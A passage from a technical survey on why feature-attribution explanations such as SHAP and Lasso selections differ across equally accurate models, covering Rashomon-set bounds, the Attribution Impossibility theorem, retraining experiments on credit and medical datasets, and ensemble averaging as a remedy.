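Uniform stability covers the worst possible dataset, so a sparse learner may be more stable on ordinary ones. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) studies a weaker condition that a single Lasso can meet. The condition fails for comparing the errors of two models if even one true coefficient is zero.

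Adding randomness is another way around the theorem. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) describes a Lasso that adds noise to its choices and is stable in a sense borrowed from differential privacy, which concerns the probabilities of outputs. The set of features it selects is stable in the same sense. But a learner that tosses a fair coin to choose between 2·x1 and 2·x2 is also stable in this sense, so this kind of stability does not guarantee that the reason given to an applicant will stay the same if the model is retrained.

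Short explanations can be unstable even when the model is not sparse. Suppose a few typing errors in the records lead a model trained with a squared penalty to give the two incomes coefficients of 1.001 and 0.999, and retraining reverses them. The model has hardly changed, but an explanation that shows only the top feature now shows a different one. The cut-off exaggerated a tiny change in the model, whereas the Lasso's explanation changed because the model itself changed substantially.

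A short list can also mislead people about the features it omits. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) points out that if several sets of genes predict a diagnosis equally well, it is misleading to show a medical researcher one set and call all the other genes redundant or irrelevant.

### When an attribution can change sign

Exact duplicates are easy to find and remove, but Brunet and colleagues also analysed correlated features, using linear models f(x) = θ·x with squared error and a penalty α on the squared coefficients. If every feature has mean zero, the SHAP attribution of feature k reduces to θk·xk. For a given input, xk is fixed, so the attribution changes sign exactly when θk does. Whether the sign is stable therefore depends on how far θk can move before the model leaves the Rashomon set.

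The loss is quadratic, so the excess loss of any model θ over the best model θ* is exactly

loss(θ) − loss(θ*) = (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*),

where A is the covariance matrix of the features with α added to each diagonal entry. The models in the Rashomon set, whose excess is at most the margin ε, form an ellipsoid centred on θ*, and the furthest that coefficient k can move within it, in either direction, is

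√(ε · (A⁻¹)kk).

The attribution can change sign if θ*k is closer to zero than this.

For independent features, (A⁻¹)kk is 1/(v + α), where v is the feature's variance. With unit variance, no penalty and a margin of 0.01, the coefficient can move by √0.01, or 0.10. If the outcome also has unit variance, this margin treats a model explaining 49 per cent of the variance as equivalent to one explaining 50 per cent. Many developers would accept that difference.

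If feature k has correlation ρ with one other feature, (A⁻¹)kk becomes 1/(1 − ρ²) and the ellipsoid gets longer. The table applies this to a coefficient whose optimal value is 0.2.

| Correlation | Furthest move | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.12 to 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.51 to 0.91 |

So at a correlation of 0.95, an applicant with a high value of this feature could learn that it helped her under one model and hurt her under another. The loss stays low because the other coefficient rises by 0.30 when θk falls by 0.32. Since the two features usually rise and fall together, the predictions differ by only about 0.1 for a typical applicant.

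With more than two features, ρ² becomes the share of the feature's variance that the other features together can predict. This share can be close to 1 even if no two features are highly correlated, so a developer who checks only pairwise correlations may miss the problem. A penalty reduces the furthest move, from 0.32 to 0.19 when α = 0.1 and the correlation is 0.95, but it also changes the optimal value.

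Whether more data helps depends on the kind of multiplicity. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) distinguishes statistical multiplicity, which shrinks as data accumulate, from structural multiplicity, which remains however much data there is. A lender with a hundred times as many records can detect smaller differences in loss, so it could reasonably reduce the margin from 0.01 to 0.0001. The coefficient could then move by only 0.03, which would settle its sign. But if the two features are always identical, the multiplicity is structural. The coefficient can then move without limit at any margin, and more records of the same kind will never settle its sign.

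The calculation bounds how much explanations could differ among acceptable models, but they may differ much less across seeds. For example, training with a squared penalty returns the same coefficients for every seed if it runs to completion.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a similar conflict for rankings of features, whatever the type of model. They write φj(f) for the overall importance of feature j in model f, which could be its average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties a ranking might have:

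- It is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φj(f) > φk(f).
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if, for every two features, it places one above the other.

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the definition takes the importance scores as given, whether or not they describe the model correctly.

The theorem has one premise, the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model f gives j the higher importance and another model f′ gives it to k. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. The proof takes four lines:

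1. Take two such features, j and k, and the models f and f′ that order them oppositely.
2. A complete ranking places one of them above the other, say j above k.
3. A stable ranking keeps that order for f′.
4. But φk(f′) > φj(f′), so a ranking faithful to f′ places k above j, and no ranking can do both.

If the ranking places k above j instead, the same argument applies with f in place of f′.

By symmetry, we can expect the premise to hold when two features are interchangeable. Suppose the lender's two incomes are no longer identical, but each equals the true income plus an independent error of the same typical size. Swapping the two columns then leaves the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged. If a model uses the incomes unequally, such as 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, swapping its inputs gives 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. Because the joint distribution is unchanged, the new model has the same expected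 loss, but its two importance scores are swapped. This works in any class of models that contains the swapped version, including linear models, decision trees and neural networks.

The argument holds only if the two features are interchangeable. If they are highly correlated but one clearly predicts the outcome better, the model with their roles exchanged has a higher loss. Caraker and colleagues report that such pairs did not change order in their retraining tests.

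Training also may not find an equally good model, even if one exists. Caraker and colleagues argue that a random training procedure with no built-in preference must produce the two orders equally often, but they exempt procedures that always return a single model, and they prove only informally that exact ties never occur. Ties do occur when a squared penalty splits the weight between identical features.

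### The checked core and the formulas

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, so it holds for any explainer and any class of models with that property.

They also derive formulas for how unequally particular kinds of model treat correlated features, but these need much stronger assumptions. The main formula is for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that whichever of two correlated features the first tree uses absorbs all the signal they share. Under these assumptions, that feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

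They compared this formula with the ratio of split counts in trained models. Depth is the number of successive splits allowed in each tree.

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives a value nearly eight times too high for trees of depth 3. One reason is that a single split divides a feature into only two groups and so captures at most 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing ρ² with 0.6·ρ² gives a good fit for trees of depth 1, but no such correction fits depth 10. Caraker and colleagues advise treating all the quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions.

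Lean has also checked the uncorrected formula, taking the assumptions as axioms. The check guarantees that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them, and the measured ratios show that the trees often do not. The formal work was still useful because it exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms.

The corresponding ratio is infinite for the Lasso, because the Lasso keeps one feature of a correlated group and drops the rest. For random forests, whose trees train independently, an informal argument suggests that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The same theorem therefore covers models that differ greatly in how unequally they treat similar features.

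### How much the theorem adds

In the theorem, "stable" means that one ranking must serve every model, and "faithful" means that the ranking must match each model. The conflict follows almost immediately, because no single ranking can match two models that order features j and k differently. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple, compare it to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, and argue that their contribution is finding the right abstraction. The comparison seems generous to me, because Arrow derived a contradiction from conditions that each look harmless, whereas the Rashomon property comes close to assuming the contradiction from the start.

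The theorem is true, but its definitions make completeness unnecessary. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j, and a stable ranking would have to do both. Even a ranking that leaves j and k unordered is unfaithful to both models. The three properties would form a real trade-off if "faithful" instead meant that a ranking places j above k only when j is at least as important as k in the model. The impossibility would still hold, but a ranking could have any two of the properties.

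The theorem also applies regardless of the size of the disagreement. Coefficients of 1.001 and 0.999 satisfy its premise just as 2 and 0 do, as long as another model reverses them. In a ranking of ten features, swapping two adjacent features gives a rank correlation of 0.988 with the original, which most people would call stable, but the swap is still a failure under the theorem.

The qualitative result does not require correlation either. Exchanging the inputs works equally well for two independent features with the same effect on the outcome, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as an escape from the result. Correlation does affect how large the disagreement can be. In the linear example with a margin of 0.01, the difference between the two coefficients can move by 0.14 if the features are independent and by 0.63 if their correlation is 0.95.

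Still, the theorem shows that better explainers cannot remove this kind of instability. If the importance scores are right for every model and the models disagree, a more accurate explainer will only show the disagreement more accurately. Caraker and colleagues describe faithfulness as a goal for explaining one model and stability as a goal for explaining a population of models. A lender can avoid the contradiction by saying whether it is explaining one model or a population.

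### Ties and partial orders

The usual response is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over many models and reporting a tie where the average gives no clear order. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, go further and report only what holds in every model in the Rashomon set. They rank feature i below feature j for a given case only if i's attribution is smaller in absolute value than j's in every such model. They leave out any feature whose attribution is positive in some models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

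In an example with four features, the outcome depends on x1 and x2 in exactly the same way, depends less on x3 at the point being explained, and does not depend on x4 at all. Five neural networks learned the task about equally well. Four of them gave x2 a larger attribution than x1, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, reversed the two. A majority vote or an average would rank x2 above x1, even though the outcome depends on them equally. The partial order places x1 and x2 above x3 without ranking them against each other, and omits x4 because its attribution is positive in some networks and negative in others.

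Checking five networks does not establish agreement across the whole Rashomon set. For linear models, Laberge and colleagues can check the whole set exactly, because the ellipsoid formula extends to any weighted sum a·θ of the coefficients. Such a sum can move by at most √(ε · aᵀA⁻¹a). They apply a version of this to house prices, using a model that adds up a separate curve or straight line for each of 15 features. For the cheapest house, the attribution for the lack of a garage was clearly negative in the best-fitting model but positive in other models within the margin, so the partial order omits it. The overall quality rating and the small first floor remained the main reasons for the low price.

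By the same formula, if two features have a correlation of 0.95 and the margin is 0.01, the difference between their coefficients can move by 0.63, but their sum can move by only 0.10. So a lender may be able to say confidently that the two incomes together raised an applicant's score, even when it cannot say which of them did. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) suggests listing the alternative models instead. If x1 and x2 are near-duplicates, and so are x3 and x4, it is more natural to report four models, each with one feature from each pair, than one model with all four features.

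A partial order depends on the margin, which the data don't determine. In the example with an optimal coefficient of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.95, the coefficient is positive in every model if the margin is below 0.0039, but not if it is 0.01. Laberge and colleagues recommend plotting the share of possible statements that hold in every model at each margin, and choosing a margin where a slight increase would change that share little. A very small margin excludes reasonable alternative models, while a very large one leaves almost no statements that hold in all of them.

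For a given margin and dataset, the partial order is the same whichever model in the set the lender deploys. New data change the set, so some statements may appear or disappear. But if at least one model is in both the old and new sets, the lender will never say that a feature raised the score and later say that it lowered it, because both statements would have to be true of that model.

The drawback is that the partial order omits details about the deployed model. An auditor examining 2·x1 needs to know that the model ignores the tax record, but the partial order does not show this. Any explanation that did would have to change if the lender switched to 2·x2. Both explanations would be correct, so their disagreement would not be evidence of a fault in the explainer.

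## Retraining experiments on feature attributions

The theorems show that explanations of equally good models can conflict, but not how often they do in practice. To find out, researchers train the same kind of model many times and compare the explanations. Their results range from almost no instability to almost total instability, depending on what they vary between runs and how they measure the difference.

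### Three risk datasets

Brunet and colleagues used records of credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. They trained 1,224 models on each dataset, using three random seeds for each of 408 combinations of model type and training settings. The model types were logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

They then formed two sets of models that a developer would have little reason to choose between. For the first, they trained the best combination of settings 100 times, changing only the seed that determined the starting weights and the order of the examples. For the second, they kept the top 3 per cent of the sweep, or 36 models. These differ in their settings and in their training data, because each seed in the sweep drew its own split between training and validation records.

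For 1,000 people outside the training data, they computed SHAP attributions under every model and compared every pair of models within a set. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the two models' lists of top features differed in their features or signs, ignoring order. It also gives the percentage in which at least one feature from either list raised the person's risk under one model and lowered it under the other.

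| Dataset | Models compared | Top 3 differ | Sign reversal in top 3 | Top 5 differ | Sign reversal in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Seed only | 51.1 | 2.3 | 67.2 | 9.3 |
| Credit card | Best of sweep | 79.4 | 36.5 | 90.3 | 54.9 |
| Delinquency | Seed only | 35.6 | 2.4 | 47.1 | 10.4 |
| Delinquency | Best of sweep | 59.9 | 11.1 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Car insurance | Seed only | 43.4 | 0.2 | 60.9 | 0.6 |
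| Car insurance | Best of sweep | 76.6 | 13.0 | 89.2 | 23.6 |

Changing only the random seed often changed a person's top three reasons but rarely reversed the direction of one, such as making an applicant's credit lines count for her instead of against her. Reversals were much more common among the best models from the sweep, reaching 37 per cent for the top three reasons on the credit card data. The experiment doesn't show how much of that increase came from the different settings rather than the different training records.

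The decisions were more stable. When the threshold accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed about 4 to 13 per cent of all applicants, depending on the dataset and the set of models.

The rates also depend on the explainer's settings. For the figures in the table, SHAP filled in unrevealed features from 100 other people's records. When Brunet and colleagues used a single average applicant instead, with the same models and people, the top three reasons on the credit card data differed in 72 per cent of seed-only comparisons, up from 51 per cent. Averaging over 100 records may smooth out some of the differences between models.

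Brunet and colleagues tested whether a lender could identify unstable explanations by looking for applicants whose predictions are uncertain. For each person, they measured how strongly the models' predicted probabilities conflicted and correlated that with the agreement between explanations. On the credit card and insurance data, the correlations lay between −0.17 and 0.23. On the delinquency data, they lay between −0.34 and −0.58, so uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations there. A lender could not know in advance which pattern its own data would follow.

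Models that make similar predictions can still have different explanations, because a prediction depends on the model's output at one point, while an explanation depends on how the output changes around that point. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features. They found a point where the best six networks gave almost the same probability but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

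### Which random choice matters most

Brunet and colleagues changed the starting weights and the order of the examples together. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports a 2026 experiment that varied them separately. The experiment used pools of 100 networks. One pool varied only the starting weights, another only the order of the examples, and a third only dropout, which switches off random units during training. A fourth pool varied all three. The experiment compared only pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

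On three tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top-ranked features, and the pool in which everything varied gave similar results. Changing only the order of the examples or the dropout left the explanations more alike. The differences between pools were smaller on two image datasets, but those experiments also used a different kind of network, so either the images or the architecture could be the cause.

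The number of good models poorly predicted how much their explanations differed. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced fewer networks within a given margin of the best one, but those networks had the least consistent explanations.

Reusing the same starting weights would therefore probably make explanations more repeatable, but the choice of weights would still be arbitrary.

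### How the measure changes the verdict

Suppose a lender retrains its model twice, producing models B and C, and all three give an applicant the same risk score. The table shows her SHAP attributions, with positive numbers for features that raise her score. Each column sums to 0.17, as local accuracy requires if the models also have the same average output.

| Feature | Original model | Model B | Model C |
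|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Income | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Credit lines | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Account age | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Job length | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Researchers have used all of the following measures to compare explanations. The first four use the size of each attribution to rank the features.

| Comparison with the original | Model B | Model C |
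|---|---|---|
| Share of top three features in common | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Share in common with the same sign (sign agreement) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sign reversal in the top three | No | Yes |
| Euclidean distance | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.997 | 0.969 |

The explanation changed under model B but not under model C when measured by feature overlap or rank correlation. It changed more under model C than under model B when measured by distance, cosine similarity or sign reversal. Sign agreement does not distinguish between the two models.

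The right measure depends on what the applicant will do with the explanation. If the lender gives her three reasons, job length replaces credit lines under model B, although both attributions are tiny and neither has changed by more than 0.02. Under model C, she sees the same three features in the same order, but any advice about her credit lines is reversed.

On real data too, how stable explanations appear depends heavily on how agreement is measured. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. On home-equity loans, which have 23 features, the SHAP explanations from two networks agreed on an average of 75 per cent of the top five features and their signs. The whole signed list matched in only 18 per cent of comparisons, and all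 23 features kept their signs in only 2 per cent.

Feature overlap scores also depend on the number of features. Two random lists of k features out of d share k/d of their entries on average. The adult income data have six features, so any two top-five lists share at least four, and the overlap cannot fall below 0.8 unless the score also requires signs to match. With the 70 features of the German credit data, random top-five lists would share about 7 per cent of their entries on average. A high overlap on a dataset with few features is therefore weak evidence of stability.

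In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) compared overlap and Euclidean distance on the same retrained networks. The two kinds of measure usually gave quite different results, and which one showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the explainer. Part of the difference comes from scaling. For two of the five explainers, they divided every distance by the largest one observed, so a distance of 0.2 means a fifth of the largest difference between any two networks. Overlap scores are not scaled this way, so the two numbers are not really comparable.

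### Surveys of many datasets

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) studied 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 100 times. They examined global explanations, which rank features by their importance to the model as a whole. They tested 14 explanation methods, ranging from linear model coefficients to SHAP. For methods that explain single cases, they summed the attributions over the training set.

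Most of the rankings were unstable. On a dataset of DNA sequences, one method scored above 0.9 for stability, on a scale where 1 means identical top features in the same order. It shuffled each feature in turn and measured how much worse a random forest's predictions became. Every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and simple models were not always more stable than complex ones.

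Gan and colleagues also report that explanations were less stable than predictions. This is partly because the two are measured on different scales. Two classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate must agree on at least 90 per cent of cases, because at most 10 per cent can contain an error by either one. Two lists of top features have no similar guarantee of overlap, especially when there are thousands of features. The comparison is still relevant to anyone who takes stable predictions as a sign of stable explanations.

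In the retraining experiments, more accurate methods did not generally have more stable explanations within a dataset. Two datasets were exceptions. In one, a genetic dataset with 71 samples, the relationship arose because the neural networks had both low accuracy and unstable explanations. Across datasets, no method showed a significant association between accuracy and stability after a correction for multiple tests. But each of these tests used only about 13 datasets of very different sizes and difficulty, so it could easily have missed a moderate association. Stronger evidence comes from comparing methods with similar accuracy on the same data. Their stability often differed greatly, so a developer cannot use accuracy to decide whether an explanation is stable.

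Caraker and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem concerns correlated features, looked for instability in 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models with different seeds and compared the importance of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10 per cent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if it had at least one unstable pair, and 52 of the 77 datasets (68 per cent) did.

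A single unstable pair is enough to count towards that figure, so it is not the share of explanations that change. Datasets with more features also have more pairs. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair whose true reversal rate is just above 10 per cent. But the true figure could also be lower, because chance can produce false positives. If only 5 per cent of all possible models would reverse a pair, three or more of 20 will still do so about 7.5 per cent of the time. A dataset with a hundred such pairs would almost certainly count as unstable if the pairs behaved independently.

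Correlation alone did not make the ranking of two features unstable. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their reversal rate was 48 per cent, close to chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its reversal rate was only 2 per cent. In a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, all three correlated pairs were stable because the features in each pair clearly differed in importance.

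The breast cancer data also show how an experiment's design can inflate measured instability. When each of 50 models had its own split into training and test data, 37 per cent of all feature pairs were unstable. The figure fell to 23 per cent when all 50 shared one split and differed only in their seed. This lower figure is the better estimate of the effect of changing the seed. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference between the two figures to the changing test cases, over which they averaged the attributions. But a new split also changes the training data, so some of the difference may be a real effect of retraining on other records.

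To see what this could mean for applicants, they simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason for denial depended on which model the lender used. The simulation's design favoured instability, because more than half of the features were partial substitutes for one another.

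### Text models

When the input is text, each word is a feature. Müller and colleagues trained 20 networks to sort news articles by topic, varying only the starting weights. The networks had an average accuracy of 91 per cent and gave nearly identical probabilities. For each of 300 articles, the researchers took pairs of networks that agreed on the topic and compared the 11 words ranked most important in each network's explanation. The explanations varied widely, and the researchers warn that updating a model is likely to change its explanations drastically even if its performance stays the same.

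They had first measured explainer noise by explaining each article ten times with the same network. LIME gave nearly the same attributions each time, with an average distance of 0.012 at the setting they later used. For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples subsets of features, the average distance between repeats was over six million with 100 samples per explanation and 0.95 with the 300 samples they used to compare networks. Even 0.95 is very large for a network whose output is a probability between 0 and 1. Much of the apparent change in the KernelSHAP explanations may therefore be noise, so the results for LIME and the gradient methods are better evidence that retraining matters for text.

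Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with five different seeds to judge whether short texts are positive or negative. They ranked words by the attention they received inside the model and found that the order of neighbouring words was unstable in 14.5 per cent of cases. One unstable pair was "not" and "bad", whose order could matter a good deal to a reader. Yet the average rank correlation for whole sentences was 0.96, which most people would call stable. With only five models, a pair counted as unstable if a single run ordered it differently. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because attention weights are not SHAP values.

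### Whether explanations form clusters

*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) looked for clusters among the explanations of retrained models to find out whether they vary a little around one account or switch between a few different ones. An average rate of disagreement does not distinguish between these two cases.

The method computes SHAP attributions for cases near the model's decision boundary and averages them, giving one list of attributions per model. It scales these lists as vectors to the same length, so only the relative attributions matter. It then divides the lists into two or more clusters and calculates a silhouette score, which is high when each list is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. If no division scores above a threshold, the method reports a single cluster.

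Bensmail found two clusters among the 200 networks trained on each of five splits of the adult income data. Average accuracy was about 85 per cent in every split, and the smaller cluster contained about 34 to 41 per cent of the networks. For cases near the boundary, capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one cluster but only weakly in the other. For one person, a network from each cluster gave a probability of 0.500, but the two networks' attributions were very different. On the breast cancer data, networks of the same design formed only one cluster.

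The clusters may be less distinct than they sound. If explanations were spread evenly along a line with no gap, cutting the line in half would give an average silhouette score of about 0.63, which is higher than any of the five scores for the income data (0.41 to 0.57). Bensmail describes the two groups as clearly separate when plotted, which is better evidence than the scores. But the method also reported two clusters for logistic regression models trained with different penalties, even though their explanations changed continuously with the penalty. When the penalty was fixed, the explanations formed one cluster. Bensmail, who has filed a provisional patent on the method, treats both two-cluster results as cases of multiple explanations, but only the income result suggests that training settles into one of two alternatives.

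If there really are two clusters, an average explanation can be misleading. Bensmail calls it a "ghost explanation" because it may not match any model that training produces. The lender example's average attributions of 2 and 2 for the two incomes illustrate this. Reporting each cluster's size and typical explanation would be more informative.

### Averaging over many models

The most common remedy for instability is to average attributions over several models. The differences between models partly cancel, so averages from two separate groups of models resemble each other more than attributions from two single models do.

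Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. It takes the average size of each feature's SHAP values in each model, and then averages these over M models. Suppose the importance of two features differs by Δ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of σ across models. The average over M models has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If the differences are normally distributed, the probability that the average puts the two features in the wrong order falls to 5 per cent when

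M = 2.71·σ²/Δ².

Settling the order of the features requires 11 models if Δ is half of σ, and 271 if Δ is a tenth of σ. If the features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough.

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which brought reversals below 1 per cent in their simulated data. This was not enough for perimeter and area in the breast cancer data:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
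|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The last column shows zero because they trained only 50 models in total, so there was just one possible average of 50 and nothing to compare it with. It does not show that 50 models are enough. By their formula, a reversal rate of 0.45 for single models implies that Δ is about 0.13σ, and getting the order right 95 per cent of the time would take roughly 160 models.

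They also propose a test for which pairs need averaging. A developer trains several models, divides the average difference in importance by its standard error, and treats the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. But the standard error shrinks as the number of models grows, so with enough models even a tiny average difference can pass. With 25 models, as in their example code, a pair can pass when Δ is only 0.39σ, although about 35 per cent of individual models would still reverse the order. The test supports a claim about what the training procedure does on average, but not about what the lender's next model will do.

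Ley and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, between the explanations of different ensembles. An ensemble is a model that pools the outputs of several networks. They built 50 ensembles of up to 20 networks each from their pool of 1,000, using no network in more than one ensemble. For loan delinquency, the typical chance that two gradient explanations had the same five top features with the same signs rose from 50 per cent for single networks to 95 per cent for ensembles of 20. On the home-equity data, that chance was near zero for single networks, and ensembles needed 12 networks to reach 40 per cent.

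Each extra network requires another training run, so Ley and colleagues tried two ways to get variety with less training. One adds small random changes to a trained network's weights many times and averages the outputs. The other trains two networks together with a path between them along which the loss stays low, and takes further networks from that path. Combining the two methods reached 40 per cent on the home-equity data with 2 trained networks instead of 12. On the income data, 4 trained networks were enough instead of 20. These methods reduce only the training, because the ensemble still has to run all the extra networks whenever it makes a prediction.

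Here too, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The following figures compare SHAP explanations of the home-equity loans from single networks, ordinary ensembles of four, and ensembles of four that use both lower-compute methods.

| Measure | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | With both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement in the top five | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Same signed top five | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
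| All features keep their signs | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Training repeatedly is often practical for tabular data. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with 500 features and checked all the correlated pairs in under two and a half minutes. A company that spends weeks training one large model could not do the same.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed a different use of ensembles in 2022, called selective ensembles. According to Ley and colleagues, these abstain when a prediction is uncertain, to avoid contradictory decisions and make explanations more consistent. This should help applicants whose outcome depends on the seed. It would help less with people whose predictions agree across seeds but whose explanations differ, and Brunet and colleagues found many of them.

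Whether an averaged explanation is faithful depends on which model the lender uses. SHAP values add up across models, so if an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its SHAP attributions are exactly the average of the members' attributions. If the lender replaces 2·x1 and 2·x2 with their average, x1 + x2, the attributions of 2 and 2 are correct for the model that makes the decision. If the lender keeps 2·x1 but reports the averaged attributions, the explanation is stable but wrong about that model.

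DASH lacks this property because it discards signs before averaging. If a feature raises the score by 2 in one model and lowers it by 2 in another, the averaged model does not use the feature, but DASH gives it an importance of 2. Its ranking summarises how much individual models use each feature and is not a substitute for an explanation of the ensemble.

An average also hides how much the models disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* recommends reporting the standard deviation of each attribution, or how often each feature appears among the most important. Telling an applicant that "income was a main reason in 55 of 100 models" would be more honest than giving an average attribution without its spread.

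### What retraining alone cannot settle

Retraining experiments compare explanations of different models, so a change could come from the models, the explainer or both. Experimenters can at least rule out noise from the explainer's random sampling, as Brunet and colleagues did by reusing the same random samples. Caraker and colleagues measured the noise instead. When they explained one neural network 20 times with different background records, 11 per cent of feature pairs in the breast cancer data were unstable. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87 per cent were unstable, so noise cannot account for most of the change.

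Removing noise does not show that the explanations are accurate. Bensmail argues that SHAP always gives the same answer for a fixed model, so the clusters must reflect real differences between models. If SHAP is calculated without random sampling, the models must differ somewhere, but the difference may be too small to matter or may appear only on the artificial inputs that SHAP assembles.

Gan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They treat stability as a prerequisite for reliability, so they distrust unstable explanations. But the attributions for 2·x1 and 2·x2 were exactly right even though they were unstable.

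Rates of disagreement are compatible with both interpretations, no matter how many models an experimenter trains. Deciding between the interpretations requires a different kind of experiment, such as varying the seeds of the model and the explainer separately, as Hwang and colleagues did, or explaining models whose workings the experimenter already knows.

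## Experiments that separate explainer error from model change

Hwang and colleagues compared model change with explainer noise by varying one seed at a time. In one set of runs, they trained the model with five seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and ran SHAP with five seeds, each of which drew a new sample of background records.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Seed that usually caused more disagreement |
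|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Training |
| German credit | 988 | 16 | Training |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer |
| Incomes in Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer |

The researchers tested five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They found some exceptions to the pattern in the last column. For each applicant or patient, they compared all ten pairs from a set of five explanations. SHAP used 100 background records and at most 1,024 subsets of features. Even with these limits, one run over the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

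Hwang and colleagues compared explanations using the Euclidean distance between attributions, the overlap between the top three features, and a measure of agreement between whole rankings that gives more weight to the top. To judge whether a distance was large, they simulated random explanations. For the Euclidean distance, they randomly divided a fixed total of attribution among the features twice and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For the rankings, they slightly shuffled one order in two independent ways and compared the results. They repeated this with different amounts of randomness and took the lowest typical distance as their threshold.

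A likely reason for the pattern is that more training data makes the models more alike but does not reduce the explainer's sampling error. In the lender's model, 2·x1, an applicant with an income of 3 has an attribution for x1 equal to twice the difference between 3 and the average income in the background sample. If incomes have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 background records has a standard error of 0.1, so the attribution varies by about 0.2 from run to run, however many records the lender used for training. With 1,600 background records, it would vary by about 0.05. On Give Me Some Credit, two explanations of the same FT-Transformer had different top-three features in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 background records, and in 19 per cent with 1,600.

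With 100 records, the rate for the same type of model was between 24 and 30 per cent on the other three datasets. These figures are defined as the shares of comparisons above the random threshold, but replacing just one of the top three features gives a distance of 0.5, which was above the threshold, so every change in the top three counted. Almost none of the Euclidean distances exceeded their own threshold. Many of the changes on Give Me Some Credit went beyond swaps near third place, since the top feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons, compared with 4 per cent on German credit and 6 per cent on diabetes.

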